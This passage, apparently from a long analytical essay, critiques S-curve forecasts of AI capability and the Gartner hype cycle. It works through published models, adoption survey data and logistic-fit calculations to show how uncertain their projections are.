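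The model also limits how much growth could follow. On 6 June 2026, reasoning is at half its ceiling by definition, and base capability is above half of its own. Neither can more than double, so the time horizon can grow at most fourfold from then on. The same rough method puts the ceiling at no more than 23 hours, or 36 hours with the 55% correction. Recent AI models manage about 40 hours on METR's newest suite. The suites are not strictly comparable, but under this model the time horizon would have approached even 36 hours only gradually, and GPT-6 Astra came out just three months after the supposed inflection point.

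Ge and colleagues can reply that they predicted a plateau only if breakthroughs stopped, and that a third component may have arrived. This reply would defend their general idea but not their published forecast, which had only two components.

### What a product of S-curves can do

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of many S-curves. It concerns k logistic components with evenly spaced inflection points:

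f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and α ≥ 2 is the gap between consecutive inflection points. The theorem gives lower and upper bounds on f for three periods.

| Period | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | one-fifth of the upper bound | e^(kx) · e^(−αk(k+1)/2) |
| jα ≤ x ≤ (j+1)α, for j from 0 to k − 1 | (1/20) · e^(−(α/2)(k−j+1)(k−j)) | e^(−(α/2)(k−j)(k−j−1)) |
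| x ≥ kα | 1/4 | 1 |

In the first period, growth is exponential at rate k. In the last, it has almost finished. Between them, the bounds imply roughly

ln f ≈ −(α/2)(k − x/α)²

The slope of this expression is the proportional growth rate, k − x/α. It falls by 1 with each inflection point. A component far below its ceiling contributes 1 to the rate and a saturated one contributes nothing, so the rate is roughly the number of components still growing. With four components, doubling takes about four times as long when only one is still growing as it did at the start.

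Ge and colleagues call the middle period "squared exponential growth", but growth in this period is slower than exponential because the squared term is negative and shrinks towards zero.

When quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add. Each logistic curve's proportional growth rate falls from the start, so the growth rate of a product of logistic curves also falls throughout, regardless of how many curves there are, what their ceilings are or how unevenly they are spaced in time. The speed-up since 2024 is therefore as much evidence against a product of logistic curves as against a single one.

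A component that arrives late can produce a speed-up. In the theorem, every component is growing from the start, as if reasoning training had been adding to progress in 2019. The fitted two-component model avoids this, because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂r, stays at 1 until reasoning appears. If the factor eventually reaches G = 1 + γ₂, it adds this much to the proportional growth rate:

θ · [σ(u + ln G) − σ(u)]

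where θ is the growth constant of the reasoning curve and u is θ times the time since its inflection point. This contribution starts near zero, rises to a peak and falls back to zero. The peak comes when the factor reaches √G. For instance, a method that eventually multiplies capability by 64 contributes most when it has multiplied it by 8, after three of its six doublings.

A late component can thus explain why progress sped up in 2024. But reasoning's contribution to the growth rate peaks before the inflection point of r, so it should have been shrinking well before June 2026. Base capability's contribution should have been shrinking too, yet METR's measurements show no clear slowdown by then. Matching those measurements would probably require another component or a much later inflection point for reasoning.

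Analysts can always add another S-curve afterwards, so a model of successive S-curves makes predictions only if they state the number, size and dates of the curves in advance.

### Counts of AI systems and papers

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) add S-curves instead of multiplying them. They fit three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

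| Wave | Inflection point | Systems the wave adds in total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | mid-2024 | 1,665 |

They conclude that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will decline around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. A second data set, the cumulative number of AI preprints from 2008 to 2023, gave similar dates.

Jin and colleagues extrapolate the date of the decline from the fitted curve's inflection point and width, with no data from the later part of the curve to support it. They define the end of a wave as two standard deviations after the inflection point, when a logistic curve is about 97% complete. This gives 2040 for systems and 2036 for papers.

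The inflection point falls just after the data end, and the forecast for 2040 is about twice the 2023 total. Sandberg and colleagues describe this pattern in fits made too early. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from academia, industry and collaborations between the two. In 2023 these three curves add up to about 770 systems, almost the same as the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to about 1,255, whereas the curve for the total levels off at about 1,743, so the data evidently do not determine the ceiling well.

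They don't determine the type of curve well either. The Akaike criterion rewards close fits and penalises extra constants, with lower scores being better. The three logistics scored 168.55, and a curve from research on financial bubbles, which describes growth speeding up towards a critical date, scored 168.88. That difference is negligible, though the logistics did have a much smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%.

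Neither data set measures capability. The count of AI systems gives a minor system the same weight as a historic one, so the total would level off if companies released fewer but much stronger models. The number of papers reflects how active researchers are and how they publish. Even a perfect forecast of both counts would not show whether the "singularity" in the paper's title is near.

The three waves still illustrate how hard it is to predict the next method from earlier ones. The second wave was about four times as large as the first, and the fitted third is 26 times as large as the second.

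### Modis's complexity curve

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, covers a far longer period. He argues that the complexity of human society follows a bell-shaped curve, is now near its peak and will soon begin to decline. On his curve, the next milestone comparable to AI arrives around 2050–2052 and adds less complexity than AI does.

His data are the dates of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, explains the method. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important and that importance is complexity multiplied by duration. The complexity a milestone adds is then

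ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the same constant for every milestone and ΔT is the number of years until the next one. He fits the rate of growth of a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped, to the first 13 values. The horizontal axis is the milestone's number in the sequence, not its date.

The fit has an R² of 0.98, but its peak is at position 13.71, beyond the last data point. The last five milestones in his list are the industrial revolution, modern physics, nuclear energy, the internet and AI, and the gaps between them are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years.

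The most recent gap is the shortest, so the measured values are highest at the end and show no decline. The falling half of the bell comes entirely from assuming that the curve is logistic.

According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis's 2002 analysis put the peak around 1990. Modis (2022) still placed society at the peak and expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078. He now dates the first of these, the AI milestone, to 2023 and the second to about 2050.

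Modis presents the method as a rough guide. It gives no information about how AI capability is changing, because AI appears in his list of milestones only as a single date. Time horizons could double many times before 2050 without adding a milestone to the list.

### Will the next method arrive?

Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade but see "no guarantee" that they will continue. They leave it to experts to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. Alexander points out that researchers keep finding new ways to generate training data when existing data run short, though he too asks how long this can go on.

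An argument from Modis supports the optimists. When clients asked what would happen to his forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had often done so during the period he had fitted, so the curve already included such events. By this reasoning, a trend that has depended on regular breakthroughs already allows for more of them. But Modis treated fracking as a "mutation" that needed its own curve, and he gives no rule for telling a mutation from a routine new product in advance.

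Counting past breakthroughs gives little guidance about when the next will come. If GPT-2 (February 2019) marks the start of one method and o1-preview (September 2024) the start of the next, the gap is 5.6 years. Assuming breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate, this single gap gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 220 years for the average wait. People also disagree about what to count. Jin and colleagues regard large language models as an extension of deep learning, so by their count no new wave has begun since about 2009.

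Evidence about where recent progress came from would be more useful. Testing each new model with its reasoning switched off, where possible, would measure base capability directly. If gains from base models and from reasoning were both shrinking while overall progress held up, a newer method would have to be making up the difference. If nearly all progress came from one ageing method, a delay in finding its successor would matter much more.

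Companies' unpublished research would also help, since methods that work in small experiments today may appear in next year's models. METR saw some of this research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, according to thezvi.

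The supply of new methods may depend on computing power as well as ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that some algorithms become useful only in larger training runs. If so, new methods would arrive more slowly if training runs stopped growing. He regards METR's failure to find obstacles as evidence against this, but considers the question open. Experiments comparing old and new algorithms at several scales would help answer it.

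AI systems might eventually develop new methods themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says humans remain central to its research. Choosing a new research direction is harder for AI systems to learn because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning works less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

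Faster help with routine work could still lead to more new methods by letting researchers test more ideas. To measure that effect, a company would have to record how many AI-assisted experiments led to improvements that it kept in later models, and whether people or AI systems had proposed them.

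## How the hype cycle works and how well technologies follow it

Gartner's hype cycle describes what people expect of a technology, while the S-curves discussed so far describe what AI systems can do, or at least something researchers treat as a sign of it.

### The five phases

Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes its five phases and roughly what share of the intended users have adopted the technology in each.

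| Phase | What happens | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger (now "innovation trigger") | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, but usually only prototypes exist | none |
| Peak of inflated expectations | The media take up the story, start-ups multiply, and the first products are expensive and hard to use | almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, and suppliers merge or close while others fix their products | under 5% |
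| Slope of enlightenment | Second- and third-generation products appear, and companies learn where the technology helps | from under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | about 30% and rising |

Linden and Fenn think most technologies follow this pattern because people react to different new technologies in much the same way. Media speculation drives the first rise in expectations, and better products and growing adoption drive the second.

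Linden and Fenn place the "plateau of productivity" where adoption starts to grow fastest, so it is almost the opposite of a plateau in AI capability.

Gartner's estimates of how long this takes vary widely. In 2003 Linden and Fenn gave two to four years for "fast-track" technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for "long-fuse" ones. Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), a Chinese-language summary of its AI hype cycle, says three to five years is common. Mark Raskino of Gartner gives 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. With a range that wide, a technology that has spent ten years in the trough may have failed or may just be slow, and an investor can't use the model to tell which.

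### How a technology gets its place on the curve

The 2003 chart labels its vertical axis "visibility", but Gartner now says the axis measures expectations. These are different, because a well-publicised failure makes a technology more visible but lowers what people expect of it.

According to Linden and Fenn, Gartner's analysts agree on a technology's position on the curve after assessing its hype and maturity. Gartner does not calculate the height of the curve from data. The Irish Times lists stock market activity, media mentions and client questions among the evidence the analysts use. Out-Law News reported that for 2005 more than 300 analysts evaluated over 1,600 technologies and trends for 68 charts.

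Linden and Fenn also explain that hype mostly determines a technology's position in the early phases, while evidence of maturity and adoption counts for more later. The descent into the trough and the climb out of it therefore don't reflect quite the same quantity. A technology can also have several positions at once. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope of enlightenment in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers.

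Another problem is that analysts only choose each technology's position on a fixed curve, which is the same for all of them. If a technology became popular without any disappointment, the charts could show this only indirectly, for instance by a jump in its position from one year to the next.

*Paper Espresso* (2026) replaces the analysts' judgment with a fixed rule that classifies AI research topics by their share of all papers. A topic is in the trough if its share is less than 65% of its peak and shows no sign of recovery. If the share has started to grow again, the topic is on the slope of enlightenment.

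By this rule, large language models are in the trough, although the number of papers about them is still growing. Suppose a topic accounts for 200 of 1,000 papers one year and 240 of 2,000 the next. Researchers have written 20% more papers about it, but its share has dropped from 20% to 12%, which is 60% of its peak and low enough to count as the trough. In a fast-growing field, the rule will put many topics in the trough while they are still growing.

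*Paper Espresso* also found that the median topic takes eight months to reach its peak and only one more to lose half its share. Some of that drop is probably noise, because the analysis includes topics with as few as 15 papers. In topics that small, a handful of papers can decide which month counts as the peak, and a month that is high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

### Adding a bell curve to an S-curve

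The usual way to construct the hype cycle mathematically is to add two curves. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, take it from a 2010 paper by Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer. A bell curve represents early excitement, which spreads from person to person and then dies away. An S-curve represents the maturity of the technology. For example:

visibility = exp(−(t − 2)²/1.28) + 0.6/(1 + e^(−(t − 6)))

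Here t is the number of years since the technology first attracted attention. The first term is the excitement, which peaks at 1 in year 2. The second is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 0.6 and an inflection point in year 6.

| Year | Excitement | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
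| 8 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Between years 2 and 4, visibility falls by almost 90% while maturity grows more than sixfold. Visibility reaches its low point after about 4.2 years. The technology is then at 14% of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate is still 86% of its initial value, and its inflection point is almost two years away.

The trough comes from the gap between the two curves. If the technology matured three years sooner, with its inflection point in year 3, visibility would fall only to about 0.48 after the peak before rising to 0.6.

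It is also very hard to tell from the total whether a recovery is coming. If the maturity term were removed, so that the technology never worked, visibility in year 3 would be 0.46 instead of 0.49, a difference no analyst could see. Estimating a ceiling from early data is difficult for the same reason.

Adding the curves also requires a common unit, which excitement and maturity don't have. The 0.6 in the formula, which sets the final level at 60% of the peak's height, is arbitrary. Estimating it from real data would require a rule for converting, say, newspaper articles into product quality.

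### Models that generate a hype curve

Adding two curves reproduces the shape but doesn't explain why excitement would collapse. In *Opinion formation dynamics*, Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019) offer an explanation based on delay. They imagine a pool of information about a new technology and measure collective enthusiasm by the number of pieces in it.

New pieces arrive at an average rate λ, all favourable at first. A group of experts can examine M pieces per month, where M is larger than λ, and always takes the oldest from the pool first. If a piece has been in the pool for less than a time T, it is still favourable, and the expert puts a fresh copy back. If it has been there longer, the technology's faults have had time to emerge, so the piece has become sceptical and the expert throws it away.

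Suppose ten new pieces arrive each month (λ = 10), the experts examine 30 (M = 30), and T is six months. At first every piece goes back, so the pool grows by ten a month. After 18 months it holds 180 pieces, and a new arrival will have to wait six months. But enthusiasm keeps growing, because the pieces reaching the experts arrived when the queue was shorter. The first sceptical ones reach them in month 24, when the pool has grown to 240. After that the experts throw away 30 a month while only ten arrive, and by month 33 the pool is down to 60. In general, the peak is (M + λ)T and the low point is λT.

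In the model, enthusiasm builds for two years and then falls by three-quarters in nine months, even without bad news from outside. The equations don't include the technology's quality, so a brilliant invention and a useless one would produce the same collapse.

This also limits what the model can explain. Under the same simplified rules, the pool refills after month 33, peaks again at 240 in month 51, then collapses again. That looks more like a recurring fashion than Gartner's slow climb to a plateau. Hashemi and colleagues deliberately model only the social half of the hype cycle, and they assume that no sceptical piece ever becomes favourable again. They show that delay is enough to cause a trough, but not that it caused any particular one.

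Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, start from research output. They assume that the cumulative number of papers in a new field, C(t), follows a logistic curve. The number of papers per year is then a bell curve, C′(t). They also assume that inventors draw on all the knowledge accumulated so far, so that patents per year are proportional to C itself, after a delay of t* years. The hype curve is the sum:

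H(t) = C′(t) + p · C(t − t*)

where p is a constant. Papers and patents aren't comparable either, so Campani and Vaglio scale the curves by hand, giving papers a maximum of 1 and patents a maximum of 0.5.

With that scaling, the formula produces a trough only if the delay t* is greater than ln 8/r, where r is the growth constant of the logistic curve. That is exactly three times as long as the number of papers takes to double in the early years. With a shorter delay, the total falls from its peak to its final level without dipping below it.

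Campani and Vaglio tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), the technology in many phone screens. They counted more than 8,000 papers and about 20,000 patents. Research took off in 1990 and patents in 1995. Papers per year peaked and patents per year levelled off, as the model predicts, but the trough did not appear because the delay was too short. The same general pattern held for several other fields, including buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped carbon molecule, and the superconductor magnesium diboride.

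They regard the test as a success, and it supports their account of papers and patents. But it only weakly supports the hype cycle, since the trough is what distinguishes the cycle from ordinary growth. The model also covers only research that leads to a useful technology. It excludes fields that produced many papers and no products, so it can't help estimate how often hype ends in failure.

### How many technologies complete the cycle

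The best-known check on Gartner's record is *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) by Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures. He wrote it after looking for a retrospective on two decades of Gartner's emerging-technology charts and finding none. The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people rarely discuss it. It also included "emergent computing", which disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which seemed almost ready but needed decades more work.

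Mullany came to believe that the typical technology does not follow the hype cycle. He argues that people think it does because they remember the technologies that succeeded and remember their own predictions as better than they were. His firm's summary, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well".

The Economist extended his work with Gartner's data and its own calculations in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover.

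If both figures refer to the same set of technologies, and those that rise again all reach widespread adoption, then out of every 100 technologies, 50 would have entered the trough, of which 20 recovered and 30 did not. The other 50 would have avoided it, either because they succeeded smoothly or because they never attracted enough attention to cause disappointment.

The Economist gives cloud computing, solar power and social media as examples of technologies that succeeded smoothly. Linden and Fenn had earlier named instant messaging and text messaging as technologies that reached wide use without much of a peak or trough. Smartphones first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, when they were already on the slope of enlightenment.

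Failures are harder to count than successes because technologies often vanish from the charts when people stop using the name. Linden and Fenn cite machine learning and statistical regression, which merged in the 1990s and re-emerged as data mining. They also describe technologies that survive inside other products, and "ghosts" that work but interest too few users. They listed video on demand as a ghost in 2003, well before streaming made it common.

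These cases could change The Economist's estimate considerably. If ten of the 30 technologies that seemed to die in the trough had lived on under another name, the recovery rate would be 60% instead of 40%. The Economist does not explain how it dealt with renaming. It quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who calls the underlying data "vibe-based" and doubts that anyone can draw definite conclusions from them.

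In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found results that did not match the model's claims. They don't dismiss hype itself, but suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop. Researchers could then identify a peak without assuming that a recovery must follow.

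Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-oja that supports the hype cycle. It covered 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five stages before achieving wide acceptance. This is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of one in five, though the two may have used different samples or different methods for deciding which stage a technology had reached. If Kaivo-oja took the stages from Gartner's charts, the result would be partly circular, because those charts place every technology on the same curve. Truong does not say how Kaivo-oja determined the stages. Truong also notes that few studies have tested the model against data collected as events unfolded.

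None of these counts gives a reliable rate of recovery, but they show that recovery from the trough is very unlikely to be automatic. Someone who argues that AI will succeed because it is "only" in the trough of disillusionment needs other evidence that the technology works.

### The cycle as a guide to timing

Gartner's defenders can reply that the hype cycle was never a forecast for individual technologies. According to Out-Law News, the company first presented it as a commentary on how people usually respond to new technology. Gartner says the charts help clients avoid adopting something too early or too late, and it now acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way". It also says in a notice that its research is opinion, not fact.

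Linden and Fenn sensibly advise companies not to buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it no longer is. They say even adventurous companies should adopt a technology before the trough only if it is strategically important to them. Technology planners should start looking in the trough, because solid products and real experience begin to appear then. Linden and Fenn recommend tools other than the hype cycle for ranking technologies against each other.

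Advice on timing still depends on a forecast, though. Suppose four in ten technologies recover from the trough and an investor loses everything on the rest. To break even, the investor would have to get back 2.5 times the cost of the successful investments. That may well be possible when prices have collapsed, so buying in the trough can make sense even if most technologies stay there. But the investor needs a recovery rate and a price to work this out, and the chart doesn't provide them.

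Gartner has also claimed that the hype cycle does more than help with timing. Linden and Fenn call the pattern of excitement and disillusionment "inevitable". Gartner says on one web page that the charts show which technologies it expects to thrive, and on another it promises a view of how a technology will evolve. *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of Jackie Fenn and Mark Raskino's book about the hype cycle, says the book claims to offer managers a proven way to anticipate innovation in their industry. These are claims about the future, so it is fair to judge them by what happened.

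### What fell in the AI winters

AI has been through several rounds of enthusiasm and disappointment, and its low periods are known as "AI winters". In 2003, Linden and Fenn classified AI as a "phoenix", their term for technologies that keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. A technology that goes through the hype cycle only once climbs out of the trough and stays out.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen define an AI winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress in AI research. These three may not fall at the same time. Expectations clearly fell in each winter. Funding also fell, according to the usual accounts, though a proper test would need spending figures for each branch of AI. It is doubtful whether capability fell.

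The first winter came in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of simple neural networks in 1969. Interest moved to expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and these produced a boom in the 1980s. These systems were hard to supply with knowledge, and another winter followed. But some researchers kept improving neural networks with several layers while the field was out of favour, and this work eventually became deep learning, the method that mattered most for later AI.

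The dates of the AI winters are also less certain than they seem. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published illustrations of AI's history and put them on a scale from −10 (the coldest point) to +10 (the warmest). The illustrations generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, yet from 2000 to 2010 there was a research boom in the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages understandable to software agents. Those years look like a winter because the standard classification of computer science files the Semantic Web under information systems, even though its subjects, knowledge representation and automated reasoning, are traditional parts of AI.

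The temperature scale can't show whether capability fell, because it records how high or low each author drew a line. Jin and colleagues' count of AI systems suggests that work continued, since the second wave in their count grew fastest during what The Economist describes as the winter of the 1990s.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen conclude that AI's history is best understood as many overlapping hype cycles, one for each technique. Software agents alone have been through more than one. In 1996 one researcher warned that information-based companies that failed to invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he and a colleague wrote that the expectations had been too high. Agents became fashionable again with language models. If each technique has its own cycle, AI as a whole has no single position on the curve, and disappointment with one technique is weak evidence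 about the next.

Interest in a technology can also be a bad guide to what is about to happen. According to The Economist, research interest in AI was still declining in 2020, a year after the trend in METR's time horizons began with GPT-2.

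## AI on the hype cycle, in adoption and in revenue

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, has moved from the peak of the hype cycle to the trough. Gartner (2023) put it at the peak in August 2023, eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and expected "transformational" benefits within two to five years. A speaker in an undated Gartner talk later said it was past the peak and starting to enter the trough. By August 2025 it was in the trough, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025).

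AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, had risen to the peak by that same month (Gartner, 2025). They were still there in 2026, according to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. Generative AI was still in the trough, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*.

Gartner attributes the disappointment to problems with cost, reliability and return on investment. According to its 2025 figures, reported by BigDATAwire, the average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in the previous year. Fewer than 30% of the people in charge of AI thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results, and only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI.

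In January 2026, Gartner (2026) expected AI to stay in the trough all year. Its analyst John-David Lovelock argued that returns had to become more predictable before businesses could truly scale up AI. In October, Gartner (2026) wrote that concerns about generative AI had moved "from model capability to application reliability and return on investment". It also expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of "cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls".

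Gartner does not claim in these explanations that AI models have stopped improving. If anything, its October statement suggests that buyers worry less about capability than they used to.

### One model in two phases

Gartner's placements depend heavily on how it divides AI into categories. Its analyst Arun Chandrasekaran acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Gartner Hype Cycle places generative AI on the peak of inflated expectations* (2023) that generative AI is not a single technology. The term covers several kinds of model as well as tools for writing prompts.

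Most of today's agents run on generative models. A company might scrap a disappointing chatbot and start testing an agent built on the same model. It would then expect less of generative AI and more of agents, even though its expectations of the model itself had risen.

In September 2026, Gartner's Japanese branch put "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at the peak of its hype cycle alongside agents and physical AI, according to ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期”* (2026). Frontier models are also generative AI, so a new version of Claude belongs both to a category at the peak and to one in the trough. The same chart puts retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, in the trough. It puts systems of several cooperating agents in the first phase, where expectations are still rising.

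Gartner also changes which technologies it includes. It dropped generative AI, multi-agent systems and reinforcement learning from its 2025 chart of emerging technologies, BigDATAwire reports. AI companies were nonetheless relying more and more on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

Separate categories help a company decide which product to buy, and Gartner notes that agent technologies mature at different speeds. But anyone arguing about AI as a whole can choose the category that suits the argument. The labels are also easy to confuse. In the January forecast, Lovelock described "AI" as being in the trough, whereas Gartner's forecasts from October 2025 and later in 2026 put only generative AI there.

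### Sentiment on Twitter

Truong tested the hype cycle on generative AI using tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, Bing AI or Microsoft Office Copilot, instead of analysts' judgments. A program called VADER scored each tweet from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and Truong plotted the scores over the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release.

The average score rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to 0.24 about a month later and settled near 0.27 in the third month. Truong interprets these movements as the hype cycle's peak, trough and later recovery, and concludes that the data validate the hype cycle.

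The evidence is much weaker than that. The recovery of 0.03 was less than a quarter of the fall, and Truong does not give the number of tweets in the sample or margins of error, so the recovery could be noise. Day 30 was also 30 December, when people may write more cheerfully about anything. The study does not include a comparison with tweets about an unrelated subject over the same weeks, which would have helped to rule this out.

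The products also changed during the study. Microsoft launched its AI version of Bing only in February 2023 and announced Copilot for its office software after the 100 days ended. A change in the average score could therefore reflect a change in what people were discussing.

Truong's timing also conflicts with Gartner's. Truong has generative AI already approaching the plateau of productivity in March 2023, five months before Gartner put it at the peak. They can't both be right about the same cycle, but Truong may have measured the novelty of one product wearing off, while Gartner was judging what businesses expected of a whole class of technology.

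Sentiment is a poor measure of expectations. Someone who tweets their fear that AI will soon take over most office jobs expects a great deal of it, but VADER would probably score the tweet as negative.

Truong also used a second program to sort the tweets into 28 emotions and matched these to stages of the Kübler-Ross curve, a model of grief that runs from shock to acceptance. Some of the matches are odd, such as relief as a sign of denial and remorse as a sign of experimentation. Most emotions in a given stage peaked in the same month, so Truong may have assigned them to stages partly by when they peaked. If so, the stages would have appeared in the right order whatever people felt.

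### How many firms use AI

The share of US firms using AI grew while generative AI was in the trough of the hype cycle. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share rose from about 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a more recent chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows an increase of more than two-fifths, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

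From December 2025 to May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% in retail.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its survey question about firms' use of AI from use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any business function", which includes office work such as drafting emails. A chart that joined the two series would show adoption nearly doubling in less than five months, from about 9% of firms at the end of June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Much of that jump probably comes from the new wording.

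A short dip in adoption can also be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that AI use had risen steadily through 2026 in firms of every size. In firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys. The survey's new wording rules out a direct comparison with 2025, but the downward trend clearly did not last.

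Other surveys give very different adoption levels because they ask different people about different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by number of employees.

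| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US firms using AI in any business function, autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by employment, winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Allen | Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | about 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms using AI, according to their executives | 69% |
| Gartner | Organisations that have deployed AI agents, 2026 | 17% |

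The Census survey also asks firms about their plans to use AI, and two comparisons with later adoption suggest that these expectations weren't inflated. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that adoption by the end of June was in line with this. Around the turn of 2026, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months, and it was 22% in July.

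In Gartner's survey of technology executives, 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and more than 60% expect to have done so within two years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that growth would require a growth constant k of about 1.0 a year. The latest Census figures imply only about 0.5 for AI use in general, so agents would have to spread twice as fast. Gartner's respondents probably work for larger organisations, which adopt AI sooner, but their plans look more like the hype that the model describes.

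### Fitting a logistic curve to adoption

A logistic curve suits adoption better than it suits capability. Firms often adopt a technology after seeing others use it, so new adoption depends on how many firms already use it and how many do not. The logistic equation multiplies these two quantities. The share of firms using a technology also cannot exceed 100%, while capability has no known upper limit.

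However, the ceiling could be lower than 100%, because some firms may never have much use for AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in the leading sectors already use it. A ceiling of 60% for the whole economy would mean that adoption across all firms eventually rises to about the level of these leaders today and stops there.

The two Census points, 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, show how much the choice matters. On a logistic curve with ceiling L, ln[y/(L − y)] rises by k per unit of time and reaches zero when y is half of L.

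With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rise from ln(18/82) = −1.516 to ln(22/78) = −1.266. That is 0.251 in eight months, or 0.0313 a month. At this rate, the log-odds reach zero, the halfway point, about 40 months (3.4 years) after July 2026.

With a ceiling of 60%, the quantity rises from ln(18/42) = −0.847 to ln(22/38) = −0.547, or 0.0376 a month. The halfway point is then only 14.5 months (1.2 years) away.

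The two curves hardly differ in the near future. The first reaches 30% adoption in about August 2027, and the second about five weeks later. But 30% is less than a third of the first curve's eventual total, while it is already the inflection point of the second.

Small changes in the data matter as well. Since both shares are rounded, the first could be anywhere from 17.5% to 18.5% and the second from 21.5% to 22.5%. This alone moves the halfway point under a 100% ceiling to anywhere between 2.6 and 4.6 years away. The newer Census figures move it again:

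| Data | Halfway point, 100% ceiling | Halfway point, 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (November 2025) and 22% (July 2026) | late 2029 | autumn 2027 |
| 17.3% (early November 2025) and 24.6% (late September 2026) | late 2028 | spring 2027 |

These dates illustrate how sensitive the calculation is and are not forecasts. Two points can't even show whether adoption is following a logistic curve.

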